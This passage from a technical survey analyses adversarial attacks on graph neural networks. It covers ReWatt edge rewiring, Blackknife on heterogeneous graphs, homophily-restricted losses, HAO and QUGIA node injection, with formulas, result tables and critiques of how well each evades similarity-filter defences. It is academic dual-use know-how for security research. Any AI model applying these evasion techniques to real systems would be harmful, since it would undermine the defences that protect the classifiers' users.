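After each rewiring, the attacker queries the victim model for the new graph's label. The reward is 1 if the label has changed and $-1/K$ if it has not, where $K$ is the largest number of rewirings allowed. With $K = 4$, the total reward is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$ for an attack that succeeds at the third rewiring and $-1$ for one that never succeeds. The attacker therefore learns to use as few rewirings as possible.

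### The argument from eigenvalues

Yao Ma and colleagues argue that rewiring is hard to notice because it barely changes some properties of the whole graph. Their argument uses the eigenvalues of the Laplacian matrix, $L = D - A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees and $A$ is the adjacency matrix. These eigenvalues, written in increasing order as $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, describe how well connected the graph is. The smallest, $\lambda_1$, is always zero. The second, $\lambda_2$, is called the algebraic connectivity, and a larger value generally means that splitting the graph requires removing more edges.

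Let $x_i$ be the eigenvector of length one that belongs to $\lambda_i$, with one entry $x_i[v]$ for each node. Adding an edge between $u$ and $v$ changes $\lambda_i$ by approximately $(x_i[u]-x_i[v])^2$, and deleting it changes $\lambda_i$ by the same amount downwards. For a rewiring, the two effects partly cancel:

$$\Delta\lambda_i \approx (x_i[v_1]-x_i[v_3])^2 - (x_i[v_1]-x_i[v_2])^2.$$

Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary smoothly over the graph, so nearby nodes have similar entries. Both squares are therefore small when $v_3$ is two steps away.

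Suppose the eigenvector entries for $\lambda_2$ are 0.50 at $v_1$, 0.45 at $v_2$, 0.35 at $v_3$ and $-0.40$ at a distant node. Adding an edge from $v_1$ to the distant node changes $\lambda_2$ by about 0.81. Also deleting $v_1$–$v_2$ reduces this change only to 0.8075, while rewiring $v_1$–$v_2$ to $v_1$–$v_3$ changes $\lambda_2$ by about 0.02. In this example, the smaller change comes almost entirely from the two-step limit rather than from pairing the addition with a deletion.

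The 2019 version extends the argument to effective graph resistance. If every edge were a resistor of one ohm, this would be the sum of the electrical resistances between all pairs of nodes. In a connected graph with $N$ nodes it equals

$$N\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{1}{\lambda_i},$$

so the smallest non-zero eigenvalues matter most. Yao Ma and colleagues say only that a similar argument applies, and the 2021 version omits this measure.

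The derivation suggests, but does not prove, that rewiring has a smaller effect on both properties, although Jin and colleagues describe this as proved. The formula for $\Delta\lambda_i$ is an approximation for small changes, and changing a whole edge is not always a small change. Nodes two steps apart tend to have similar eigenvector entries, but they do not always. Yao Ma and colleagues write only that rewiring is "likely" to have small effects.

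### ReWatt's results

The victim was a three-layer GCN trained on three datasets of social network graphs. On two of them, the attacker was tested on only 2 per cent of the graphs. For REDDIT-MULTI-5K that is about 100 graphs, so each graph accounts for about one percentage point of the result.

With one rewiring per graph, ReWatt changed the label of 14.4 per cent of graphs in REDDIT-MULTI-12K. RL-S2V, an earlier reinforcement-learning attack that can add or delete edges freely, changed 9.5 per cent with two edge changes. With three rewirings, ReWatt changed 23.4 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for RL-S2V with six edge changes. With these same budgets, both attacks changed 18.0 per cent on REDDIT-MULTI-5K, and ReWatt had a clear lead only on IMDB-MULTI, where it changed 22.6 per cent and RL-S2V changed 3.3 per cent.

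The next table shows how much the two-step limit reduces the attack's success rate, measured as the percentage of graphs whose label changed. The attacker could rewire up to 3 per cent of each graph's edges.

| Dataset | Random rewiring | ReWatt | ReWatt with any node as $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 21.6 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 16.9 | 27.0 | 30.3 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1.7 | 22.6 | 23.6 |

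The limit caused a drop of 6.3 percentage points on the largest dataset but only one on IMDB-MULTI. Graphs in IMDB-MULTI average 13 nodes and 66 edges, and a 13-node graph can have at most 78 edges. Almost any node that is not a neighbour is probably two steps away, so the limit excludes very little.

Yao Ma and colleagues also checked whether rewiring splits graphs into disconnected parts. Among the REDDIT-MULTI-12K graphs that ReWatt had attacked successfully, the average number of disconnected parts rose from 2.6 to 3.02. The same number of additions and deletions raised it to 5.2. Rewiring increased the number of parts in 20 per cent of the graphs, compared with 87 per cent for additions and deletions.

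An added edge can never split a graph, so the increase to 5.2 must come from deletions, and these figures are of little use for judging attacks that mostly add edges. The figures also show that many test graphs were already in several parts, which is a problem for the eigenvalue argument. Such graphs have an algebraic connectivity of zero and an infinite effective resistance, so neither measure is informative for them.

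ReWatt's definition of a subtle change is based only on the graph's structure, so in a citation graph, a paper two steps from the target might share no words with it. Even if limiting new edges to nodes two steps away weakens the attack only slightly in these tests, it could weaken attacks on node classification more, because useful candidates at that distance are probably scarce.

### Blackknife and heterogeneous graphs

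*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) rewires edges to attack node classification on heterogeneous graphs, and adds feature similarity as a criterion. Its IMDB graph, which is unrelated to IMDB-MULTI, links films to actors and directors, and the model has to predict each film's genre.

Each rewiring replaces an edge with another of the same type. The attacker can exchange one actor for another but not for a director, so a film keeps its numbers of actors and directors. The actors' degrees still change. Label homophily is harder to apply, because only one end of the edge, the film, has a genre label.

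In this evasion attack, the attacker sees only the target's own edges and the raw features of the target, its neighbours, and a limited pool of possible new neighbours. The attacker never sees the victim model's outputs but knows the true label of every target, which is a considerable advantage.

The pool consists of the 5 per cent of nodes closest to the target's current neighbours, which may still be many candidates. The ACM graph of papers has 11,252 nodes of all types and the DBLP graph of authors has 26,198, so the pool has at most about 560 nodes for ACM and 1,310 for DBLP. It is smaller once the attacker keeps only nodes of the right type.

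### The surrogate model

The attacker joins the visible surroundings of all targets into one graph and trains a surrogate on it. Its layers resemble those of a GCN but have separate weights for each type of edge:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Bigl(W_0\,h_i + \sum_r W_r\,m_{i,r}\Bigr).$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the vectors for node $i$ before and after the layer. The vector $m_{i,r}$ is the sum of the vectors of node $i$'s neighbours along edges of type $r$, divided by a normalising constant. The matrix $W_0$ multiplies the node's own vector, and each edge type $r$ has its own matrix $W_r$.

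To test how much information such a limited view contains, Gao and colleagues trained a separate model on nodes and their immediate neighbours. It classified 91.8 per cent of test nodes correctly on ACM, 79.5 per cent on DBLP and 56.4 per cent on IMDB. Its accuracy on the training nodes was above 99 per cent on all three graphs, so on IMDB it mostly memorised the training labels. Blackknife's surrogate trains on the targets' labels and could memorise them too, which would make its gradients a poorer guide to the victim model.

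The paper also proves that, in a simplified linear surrogate, adding layers never brings in information from outside the visible graph and repeated averaging converges. Under certain conditions, different edges between the same nodes give the target different representations. These results do not establish that a change that misleads the surrogate also misleads the victim model.

### From soft edges to whole ones

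A rewiring is all or nothing, so the attacker first works with edges of fractional weight. Each possible change $i$ gets a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the edge has the weight

$$w_i = b_i + (1-2b_i)\,s_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for an existing edge and 0 for a missing one. Raising $s_i$ gradually removes an existing edge or gradually adds a missing one.

The attacker then alternates between a gradient step and a projection. The gradient step, taken on the surrogate, shifts the numbers $s_i$ to increase the score of the strongest wrong class relative to the right one. The projection moves them back within the budget and makes deletions and additions of each edge type have the same total. For example, if $s_i$ is 0.6 both for deleting $b$ and for adding $p$, then $b$ has a weight of 0.4 and $p$ has a weight of 0.6, which add up to $b$'s original weight of 1.

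After the search, the attacker turns the fractional changes into whole ones. For each type of edge, the attacker pairs the highest-scoring deletions with the highest-scoring additions, up to the budget of $c$ pairs. This rounding can change the effect of the attack. For example, if the search has divided the new weight equally between two candidates, the attacker has to choose one, and adding that edge in full may affect the target differently from the mixture.

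### The similarity penalty

During the search, the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal J + \lambda_{\text{bl}}\,\mathcal R_{\text{ood}} - \lambda_{\cos}\,\mathcal L_{\cos}.$$

The first term, $\mathcal J$, is the surrogate's margin in favour of a wrong class. The term $\mathcal R_{\text{ood}}$ rewards changes that a structural classifier fails to detect, and $\mathcal L_{\cos}$ penalises new neighbours that are less similar to the target than the old ones. The two $\lambda$ values set the weights of the terms.

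For a single pair in which $v$ replaces $b$, the similarity penalty amounts to

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \cos(x_t,x_b) - \cos(x_t,x_v)\bigr).$$

The penalty is 0 if the new neighbour is at least as similar to the target as the old one. In the example, the cosine between $t$ and $b$ is $2/3$, so the penalty is 0 for $p$, $1/3$ for $s$ and $2/3$ for $q$.

The standard depends on which edge the attacker deletes. If the attacker deletes the edge to $a$, which has the same words as $t$, the penalties rise to $1/3$, $2/3$ and 1. Deleting an edge to a neighbour that shares no words with $t$ would remove the penalty from every addition. The attack treats the deleted edge's similarity as fixed during each gradient step, so the penalty does not directly encourage deleting dissimilar neighbours. But the attack recalculates that similarity before every step, and if a target has one dissimilar neighbour, the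 attacker can still replace it with another with little or no penalty.

The table applies the penalty to all four candidates, using the neighbours assumed in the earlier two-layer calculation. It also gives two versions of the shift towards class B. The actual shift includes the candidate's own neighbours, while the visible shift leaves them out because a Blackknife attacker cannot see them.

| New neighbour | Class | Penalty when it replaces $b$ | Visible shift | Actual shift |
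|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | A | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| $p$ | B | 0 | 0 | +0.625 |
| $s$ | B | 0.33 | +0.375 | +0.875 |
| $q$ | B | 0.67 | +0.75 | +1.125 |

If the attacker uses the visible shift in place of $\mathcal J$ and does not use the structural classifier, it chooses $q$ as long as $\lambda_{\cos}$ is below 1.125. Above that value, $p$ and $r$ tie at zero, and the attacker cannot tell the harmful paper $p$ from the harmless $r$, because $p$ does its damage entirely through neighbours the attacker cannot see. A heavy penalty can therefore make the attack weaker than necessary, because an attacker with a limited view has difficulty finding candidates that are both similar and damaging.

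### The structural classifier

The structural classifier learns to distinguish clean local graphs from attacked ones. The attacker alternates between training this classifier and updating the soft edges. After each update, the attacker rounds the soft edges to whole edges and uses the resulting graphs as new examples of attacks. As the classifier gets better at recognising the current attack, the attack has to change to avoid detection.

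The classifier's miss rate is the share of attacked graphs it labels as clean. A high miss rate shows only that the attack evades a detector the attacker built. A defender's detector could use information that this attacker lacks, such as the degrees of the actors at the other ends of the changed edges.

### Attack strength and the pruning test

Gao and colleagues tested Blackknife on ACM, DBLP and IMDB against five victim models, including HAN, HGT and SimpleHGN, which each combine information from different node types in their own way. Blackknife had the highest mean attack success rate in 41 of 45 settings. The other attacks could make two single-edge changes for each Blackknife rewiring, so the number of changes was comparable.

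Three rewirings can be a large change even though the target's degree stays the same. For example, a film with four edges keeps only one of its original neighbours.

In the pruning test, the defender removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features before HGT classifies the targets. With three rewirings, Blackknife's attack success rate fell from 84.3 to 83.3 per cent on ACM and from 69.0 to 68.2 per cent on DBLP. On IMDB it fell from 63.0 to 54.2 per cent, so the defence prevented about one in seven successful attacks.

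The small losses on ACM and DBLP are weak evidence that Blackknife chooses natural-looking edges. Pruning hardly reduced the success of most other attacks on these graphs either, so these results don't show which attack is hardest to notice.

An earlier version of the paper contains similar results. Its attacker had no similarity penalty or structural classifier, but could query the victim to find out which changes worked. The table gives the ASR on HGT, in percent, before and after pruning, with the revised attack in the last row.

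| Attack | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGAttack | 28.6 → 27.7 | 44.2 → 42.8 | 32.4 → 0.7 |
| RL-S2V | 32.3 → 10.6 | 47.3 → 49.1 | 47.0 → 7.8 |
| GHAttack | 22.5 → 38.5 | 58.1 → 58.2 | 36.7 → 24.3 |
| Blackknife, earlier version | 69.6 → 60.0 | 82.0 → 80.5 | 97.6 → 42.8 |
| Blackknife, revised version | 84.3 → 83.3 | 69.0 → 68.2 | 63.0 → 54.2 |

On DBLP, pruning barely affected any attack, possibly because the cut-off in the earlier tests was only 0.01. In the example graph, a defender with that cut-off would remove an edge from $t$ to $q$ but keep one from $t$ to $s$, although $s$ shares only one word out of three with $t$.

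The earlier version also reports that HGAttack failed on every target against four of the five victim models on ACM and DBLP. An attack designed for heterogeneous graphs should do better than that, so either it transfers very badly or it did not work as intended in these tests. Blackknife's lead over HGAttack in those settings is therefore weak evidence of Blackknife's strength.

Two other defences in the earlier version judged edges by how close their nodes were in the graph, and Blackknife fared worse against them. On DBLP its ASR fell from 82.0 to 55.2 per cent under both. On IMDB it fell from 97.6 per cent to 22.0 and 24.5 per cent, below GHAttack's 37.4 and 31.3 per cent.

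### How much the penalty adds to the pool

The pool may make the similarity penalty largely redundant. It contains nodes close to the target's present neighbours, and these will often be about as similar to the target as the neighbour they replace. In the example, $p$ and $r$ are the two candidates most similar to the target's neighbours. If the pool contained only these two, every penalty for replacing $b$ would be zero and $\lambda_{\cos}$ would have no effect.

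The ablations, in which Gao and colleagues varied parts of the attack, fit this explanation. The similarity penalty helped the attack evade detection mainly on IMDB, where raising its weight also lowered the ASR. On ACM, the ASR stayed fairly high across many settings, but the structural classifier's miss rate peaked only in a narrow range.

IMDB is also where the pool alone seems least sufficient. The earlier version had the 5 per cent pool but no penalty, and it lost more than half of its successes on IMDB to pruning, while the revised attack lost 14 per cent. The penalty probably accounts for some of this improvement, but its effect can't be isolated because the two versions differ in other ways. The earlier attacker chose changes by querying the undefended victim, and its budget of three counted single edge changes instead of pairs.

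Gao and colleagues do not say whether the other attacks had to choose from the same pool. If they did, the pool could explain why pruning barely affected them on ACM and DBLP. If they did not, pruning barely affected even attacks without a similarity restriction, so it was too weak a test on these graphs to measure the benefit of such a restriction. Either way, the ACM and DBLP results do not show that the penalty is necessary.

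The comparison of attack strength also depends on whether the other attacks were limited to the same pool. If they were, they had fewer damaging edges to choose from than their designs assume. If they could use the whole graph, they had an advantage over Blackknife, which would make its higher ASR more impressive. Running every attack with and without the pool, and Blackknife with and without the penalty in each case, would separate the effects of the pool and the penalty.

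### Limitations of Blackknife

Gao and colleagues name two main limitations. The surrogate cannot represent changes beyond the target's immediate neighbours, so the attacker cannot plan for defences that repair a graph using information from further away. The attack also requires a batch of targets with visible edges and known labels, because these are the surrogate's only training data. The targets in the earlier experiments were 10 per cent of all films, papers or authors, whereas an attacker interested in a single film would have only one labelled example.

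The paper compares degrees before and after each attack for the target nodes, but not for the nodes at the other ends of the rewired edges. It finds that Blackknife leaves the targets' degrees unchanged, which is guaranteed because each deletion is paired with an addition. The attacker cannot see the other nodes' degrees, so it cannot avoid those where an extra edge would stand out.

The experiments also attack each target separately. If an attacker combined these attacks on one graph, several targets might gain edges to the same few nodes, since each search favours candidates that look similar to the target and push the surrogate towards a wrong class. An actor who appeared in dozens of additional films would be easy to notice, even if every film had as many actors as before.

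## Limiting the change in homophily across the graph

Blackknife's similarity penalty compares each new edge with the one it replaces. An attacker can instead limit how much all the rewired edges together change the graph's homophily. Two methods from 2022 do this by adding a homophily term to the attack objective. In tests, such a term usually makes an attack weaker against an undefended model but stronger against a similarity filter, a defence that removes or down-weights edges between nodes with dissimilar features.

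### Limits on edges and limits on the graph

An edge limit applies to each new edge separately. If the two nodes it joins must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, the attacker in the example graph may connect $t$ to $p$ or $r$ but not to $s$ or $q$. A graph limit applies only to a total or an average across the graph. The attacker may then connect $t$ to $q$, which shares no words with it, and can offset some of the drop in homophily by connecting very similar papers elsewhere.

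Limiting the change in average homophily across the graph hardly restricts an attack on one node, because changing a few edges barely affects the average, as with BadGraph. Such a limit therefore matters mainly for attacks on many nodes at once. For a single target, the attacker would need to limit the change in that node's own homophily.

Either kind of limit can be a hard constraint or a penalty. With a hard constraint, the attacker discards every change that would break the limit, as Nettack does for the degree distribution. With a penalty, the attacker lowers the score of a change according to how much it reduces homophily, and can still make the change if it does enough damage. A penalty is easy to combine with gradients because it varies smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that the final graph stays within any limit.

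### A loss that restricts label homophily

Liu and colleagues designed their restricted loss for poisoning attacks that aim to lower accuracy across the whole graph. The attacker measures label homophily using the true labels of the training nodes and the surrogate model's predictions for all other nodes. The surrogate makes these predictions on the clean graph, so the measure changes only when the edges change.

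Using a whole budget of 5 per cent of the edges to add inter-class edges would lower homophily by 4.8 per cent of its original value. The attacker limits the fall to a smaller value, $\varepsilon$, such as 1 or 2 per cent.

Let $A^{(t)}$ be the adjacency matrix after $t$ changes. The share of the permitted fall that the attacker has used so far is

$$\rho = \frac{h(A)-h(A^{(t)})}{\varepsilon\,h(A)},$$

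and the restricted loss is

$$\mathcal L = (1-\rho)^2\,\mathcal L_{\text{atk}} + \rho^2\,\mathcal L_{\text{hr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is the surrogate's average confidence in the nodes' labels, and $\mathcal L_{\text{hr}}$ is the squared difference between the original and the current homophily. The attacker wants both to be small.

The attack is greedy, like the gradient-based attacks described earlier, so the loss influences it by changing the gradient at each step. At the start $\rho$ is 0, and the attacker chooses the edge that does the most damage. When homophily has fallen by half the permitted amount, both terms have a weight of 0.25. At $\rho = 1$ the attack term has no weight, and the change with the strongest gradient is one that restores homophily. Making that change lowers $\rho$ and gives the attack term some weight again. In plots for Citeseer and Cora-ML with $\varepsilon$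 at 2 per cent, homophily first falls and then levels off.

The formula does not make $\varepsilon$ a strict limit. The factor $(1-\rho)^2$ rises again above $\rho = 1$, and at $\rho = 2$ the attack term has its full weight again, although the homophily term then has a weight of 4.

### Which changes the restriction favours

The four possible changes affect homophily by different amounts. The table gives the approximate effect of each in units of $1/|E|$, with values for a graph whose homophily is 0.744, as Liu and colleagues report for Cora.

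| Change | Effect on homophily | Value at $h = 0.744$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add an inter-class edge | $-h$ | −0.744 |
| Delete a same-class edge | $-(1-h)$ | −0.256 |
| Add a same-class edge | $+(1-h)$ | +0.256 |
| Delete an inter-class edge | $+h$ | +0.744 |

On Cora, which has 5,069 edges, a permitted fall of 1 per cent in homophily allows about 51 inter-class additions out of a budget of 253 changes. To add more, the attacker has to offset each further inter-class edge with about three same-class additions or one deletion of an existing inter-class edge. Replacing a same-class edge with an inter-class one lowers homophily more than adding an inter-class edge does, so the same limit allows only 37 such rewirings.

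The restriction can also make deletions more attractive. In the earlier label-propagation example with three same-class neighbours and one other, an addition lowered the target's confidence by 0.15 and a deletion by 0.08. But per unit of change in homophily, the addition lowers it by 0.20 and the deletion by 0.33. An attacker who reaches the homophily limit before using up the budget should therefore delete more edges. Deletion doesn't help when all the neighbours share the target's class.

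### What the restriction costs

Liu and colleagues tested the loss with the attack allowed to change up to 5 per cent of the edges. They retrained three undefended models on the altered graphs: a GCN, GraphSAGE, and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table gives accuracy in per cent and label homophily computed from the true labels.

| | No attack | No restriction | $\varepsilon$ = 4% | $\varepsilon$ = 3% | $\varepsilon$ = 2% | $\varepsilon$ = 1% |
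|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora: homophily | 0.744 | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.727 |
| Cora: GCN | 81.7 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Cora: GAT | 81.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Cora: GraphSAGE | 80.8 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 70.7 |
| Citeseer: homophily | 0.587 | 0.549 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.569 |
| Citeseer: GCN | 69.9 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
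| Citeseer: GAT | 68.2 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Citeseer: GraphSAGE | 69.8 | 56.5 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 | 60.6 |

With the tightest restriction, homophily on Cora falls by 0.017 instead of 0.042, and the GCN loses 8.8 points of accuracy instead of 13.0. Across both graphs and all three models, the restricted attack does 60 to 73 per cent as much damage as the unrestricted one. This loss of 27 to 40 per cent is more than the "small fraction of attack performance" that Liu and colleagues describe.

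Loosening the restriction brings diminishing returns. When $\varepsilon$ rises from 1 to 4 per cent on Cora, the fall in homophily nearly doubles, but the damage to the GCN grows by only a quarter. Even at 1 per cent, the attack did more harm to the GCN on Cora than five of the six earlier, unrestricted methods in the same tests. On Citeseer, three of the six did more harm than the restricted attack.

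Measured homophily fell by more than $\varepsilon$ in every case. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, it fell by 2.3 per cent of its value on Cora and by 3.1 per cent on Citeseer. One likely reason is that the attacker measures homophily with predicted labels, while the table uses the true ones. An edge that seems to join two nodes of the same class may join nodes of different classes.

Without a restriction, the reported drop in homophily was 5.6 per cent on Cora and 6.5 per cent on Citeseer, but a budget of 5 per cent of the edges can lower it by at most 4.8 per cent on either graph. Liu and colleagues may have counted edges differently for the budget and for the homophily ratio. The trend across the columns is clear, but the exact distance from $\varepsilon$ is unreliable.

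### Homophily unnoticeability

An attack can stay within a limit on average homophily and still change the distribution. Suppose half the nodes in a graph have a node-centric homophily of 0.4 and the other half 0.8. If an attacker changed every node's homophily to 0.6, the average would stay the same.

Chen and colleagues therefore define their constraint on the whole distribution. Let $\mathcal H_G$ be the distribution of node-centric homophily over all nodes of the clean graph, and $\mathcal H_{G'}$ the distribution after the attack. An attack is homophily unnoticeable if

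$$m(\mathcal H_G, \mathcal H_{G'}) \le \Delta_{\mathcal H},$$

where $m$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions and $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest shift the attacker will accept. The definition leaves the choice of $m$ open. One candidate is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses.

Like other graph-level limits, this one is loose for small attacks. If an attacker changes the homophily of ten nodes in Cora, the gap between the cumulative distributions cannot exceed $10/2{,}708$, or about 0.4 per cent, however unusual the new values are.

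### Why new nodes needed a penalty

Chen and colleagues developed the constraint for injection attacks, which add new nodes, and compare these with an attack that only adds edges between existing nodes. For every edge $u$–$v$ that the edge-adding attacker would add, an injection attacker can instead insert a new node $w$ between $u$ and $v$ whose features have the same effect on the prediction. The injection attacker can then improve those features, so injection can do at least as much damage to a simplified, undefended GNN with an equal or smaller budget.

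This extra damage comes with lower similarity. Chen and colleagues prove, for the simplified model, that the cosine between the new node and its target never rises as the attacker improves the features with gradient steps. It can fall below zero. A filter that removes every edge with a cosine of zero or less would then delete all the injected edges but might keep some of those added between existing nodes.

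A hard limit would not make such an attack work, because if the attacker first improved the features without regard to the limit and then removed every edge that broke it, no injected edges would remain. Chen and colleagues concluded that the attacker has to consider homophily while choosing the features.

### The Harmonious Adversarial Objective

Their method, the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO), subtracts a homophily term from the loss that the attacker minimises:

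$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(G') - \lambda\,C(G,G'), \qquad C(G,G') = \frac{1}{|V_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{new}}} h_u.$$

$V_{\text{new}}$ is the set of injected nodes, $h_u$ is the node-centric homophily of node $u$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker will give up for more homophily. At $\lambda = 0$, the attack is unrestricted. The attacker can add the term to almost any existing injection attack.

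HAO only approximates the definition above. It rewards high average homophily among the new nodes, but does not compare the homophily distributions before and after the attack. It also ignores the homophily of existing nodes that gain a neighbour. Because it always treats higher homophily as better, it would favour new nodes with a value of 0.95 even in a graph where typical nodes have a value of 0.5, and those new nodes might stand out.

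Chen and colleagues suggest using similarity filters as the practical test instead, and counting an attack that gets past them as approximately unnoticeable. They prove that an attack with HAO does at least as much damage against one such filter as the same attack without it. The proof assumes a linearised GNN, features that encode only the class, and a filter that removes edges whose endpoints are no more similar than those of the least similar genuine edge.

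### What carries over to rewiring

An attacker who rewires edges between existing nodes cannot change the nodes' features, so the similarity between any two nodes is known before the attack starts. The attacker can therefore check each candidate edge against a hard limit, much as Nettack checks degrees, and the main argument for using a penalty instead does not apply. However, if no existing node is both similar enough and harmful, the attacker cannot create one.

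The objective still works if $C$ averages over the three nodes whose neighbourhoods change (the target, the old neighbour and the new one). Chen and colleagues also describe a version of their attack that alternates between choosing edges and improving features, with a separate weight for each step. Rewiring uses only the edge-choosing step.

The example graph shows how the weight affects the choice. The table includes only the target's own homophily and uses the neighbours assumed in the two-layer calculation, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are connected only to $t$. Its homophily values therefore differ from those in the first table of measures.

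| New neighbour in place of $b$ | Shift towards class B | Node-centric homophily of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | +0.625 | 0.934 |
| $s$ | +0.875 | 0.847 |
| $q$ | +1.125 | 0.828 |

The attacker picks the candidate with the highest sum of the shift and $\lambda$ times the homophily. This is $q$ when $\lambda$ is below about 4.7 and $p$ when it is above. No value of $\lambda$ leads to $s$, which lowers homophily almost as much as $q$ but does less damage. Changing $\lambda$ can switch the attack abruptly from the most conspicuous candidate to the least conspicuous one. With a hard limit of 0.84, the attacker would instead choose $s$.

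### Results against similarity filters

Chen and colleagues tested HAO with 38 defence models on six datasets. The attacker changed the graph after training and used a three-layer GCN as the surrogate. The next table shows accuracy (in per cent) without and with HAO for attacks that aim to misclassify as many nodes as possible. Each value is the accuracy of the similarity filter that held up best against that attack.

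PGD places the new nodes at random and uses gradients to improve their features. AGIA uses gradients to choose edges as well, while TDGIA and its variant ATDGIA choose edges with a rule that estimates which nodes are vulnerable. Computers is a network that links products customers buy together.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | OGBN-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.74 | 74.85 | 93.17 | 70.77 |
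| PGD | 83.08 → 52.60 | 74.70 → 69.05 | 84.91 → 79.33 | 68.18 → 55.38 |
| AGIA | 83.44 → 47.24 | 74.72 → 70.24 | 85.21 → 75.14 | 68.07 → 59.32 |
| TDGIA | 83.44 → 56.95 | 74.76 → 60.91 | 88.32 → 74.77 | 64.49 → 49.36 |
| ATDGIA | 83.07 → 42.18 | 74.72 → 61.08 | 86.03 → 80.86 | 66.95 → 45.59 |
| Network without edges | 61.75 | 65.55 | 84.14 | 52.49 |

Without HAO, none of the four attacks lowered the best filter's accuracy on Cora by more than 3 points. With it, they lowered accuracy by 29 to 44 points, to below that of a network that ignores edges and classifies each paper by its words alone.

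HAO had less effect on models that combined several defences. Some of these also used layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, or adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately altered inputs. On Cora, the best of these models still classified 75 to 79 per cent of nodes correctly under the four attacks with HAO.

Chen and colleagues say that HAO makes attacks somewhat less damaging against an undefended GCN, and more so as $\lambda$ grows. HAO still lowered the average accuracy across their defended and undefended models in nearly every case, but by varying amounts. On Cora, adding HAO to AGIA lowered average accuracy from 60.1 to 53.8 per cent, while adding it to TDGIA lowered it only from 66.9 to 65.2. For AGIA on OGBN-Arxiv, average accuracy did not change.

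HAO also helped on heterophilous graphs, which surprised Chen and colleagues because neighbours in such graphs typically aren't very similar. They suggest that GNNs may rely on another pattern there, such as nodes of the same class having similar mixtures of classes among their neighbours.

### How well HAO preserves the distribution

Chen and colleagues report that HAO kept the distribution of node-centric homophily close to the original. In a later paper, *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023), Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues combined HAO with AGIA and plotted the similarities between pairs of nodes in Cora before and after the attack. The distribution still shifted towards lower similarity, but the shift was smaller when the attacker added fewer nodes.

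Sharma and colleagues tested HAO under different conditions from the original ones. They retrained the model on the altered graph, whereas HAO's designers had attacked a model that was already trained. They also allowed far fewer feature changes than HAO normally uses, which left the attacker less room to make the new nodes similar to their neighbours. Finally, they compared pairs of nodes, while HAO rewards a node's similarity to its whole neighbourhood. These two measures gave different results for $r$ in the example graph.

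A separate comparison supports the same conclusion. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* measured node-centric homophily after an attack with TDGIA and found that HAO brought the distribution much closer to the original. HAO was less effective with binary features, such as Cora's, than with continuous ones. The paper attributes this to HAO's reliance on gradients, which suit features that can change in small steps.

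Attacks can also change the similarity distribution in ways other than shifting it to the left. Sharma and colleagues' own attack, NICKI, trains a model to generate features typical of a chosen class and connects the new nodes to members of that class. On Citeseer, it shifted the similarities to the right, making the graph look more homophilous than before. On Cora, it created a peak, with many pairs at nearly the same similarity. Both changes would violate a strict limit on changes to the distribution.

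A filter nevertheless made the NICKI attack more damaging on Cora. The attack lowered a plain GCN's accuracy on the class under attack from about 82 per cent to 71.0 per cent. It lowered the accuracy of EGNNGuard, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes, from a similar level to 8.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues believe that the filter removed genuine edges and kept the false ones. These figures cover a single class, with one new node for every ten nodes in it, so they may not hold for attacks on other nodes.

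### QUGIA

In 2025, the query-based attack paper examined the cost of HAO more closely and proposed QUGIA, an attack meant to avoid it. QUGIA has no homophily term. It tries to keep the new nodes similar through the way it creates them:

1. The attacker picks a target, starting with those that have the most neighbours among the nodes to be classified.
2. The attacker adds a new node and connects it to the target and to some of those neighbours, chosen at random.
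3. The new node starts with an exact copy of the target's features.
4. The attacker changes a fixed number, $K$, of these features. Each one moves to the lowest or the highest value found in the graph, whichever is further away.
5. The attacker queries the victim model and keeps the new set of changes only if it brings the nodes closer to misclassification.

The attacker repeats the last two steps, learning from earlier queries which features are worth changing. The search stops when the model misclassifies the target and its chosen neighbours, or after the maximum number of rounds.

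The fixed $K$ strictly limits how much the new node can differ from the target. If the target is a paper with 30 words and the attacker changes ten, the cosine between the two nodes is $30/\sqrt{30 \cdot 40} \approx 0.87$ when all ten changes are additions and $20/\sqrt{30 \cdot 20} \approx 0.82$ when all ten are removals. The new node's similarity to the target's neighbours depends on how similar those neighbours already were to the target.

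The next table compares attacks that add nodes equal to 5 per cent of the graph. The undefended values are averages over GCN, GAT and APPNP (a GNN that keeps adding a node's own information back in as it combines information from neighbours). The defended values are averages over three similarity filters. Lower values mean more damage.

| Attack | Cora, undefended | Cora, defended | Citeseer, undefended | Citeseer, defended | OGBN-Arxiv, undefended | OGBN-Arxiv, defended |
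|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 0.899 | 0.984 | 0.947 | 0.994 | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 0.929 | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.934 | 0.909 |
| AGIA | 0.920 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.992 | 0.881 | 0.990 |
| AGIA with HAO | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.889 | 0.856 |
| QUGIA | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.778 | 0.765 |

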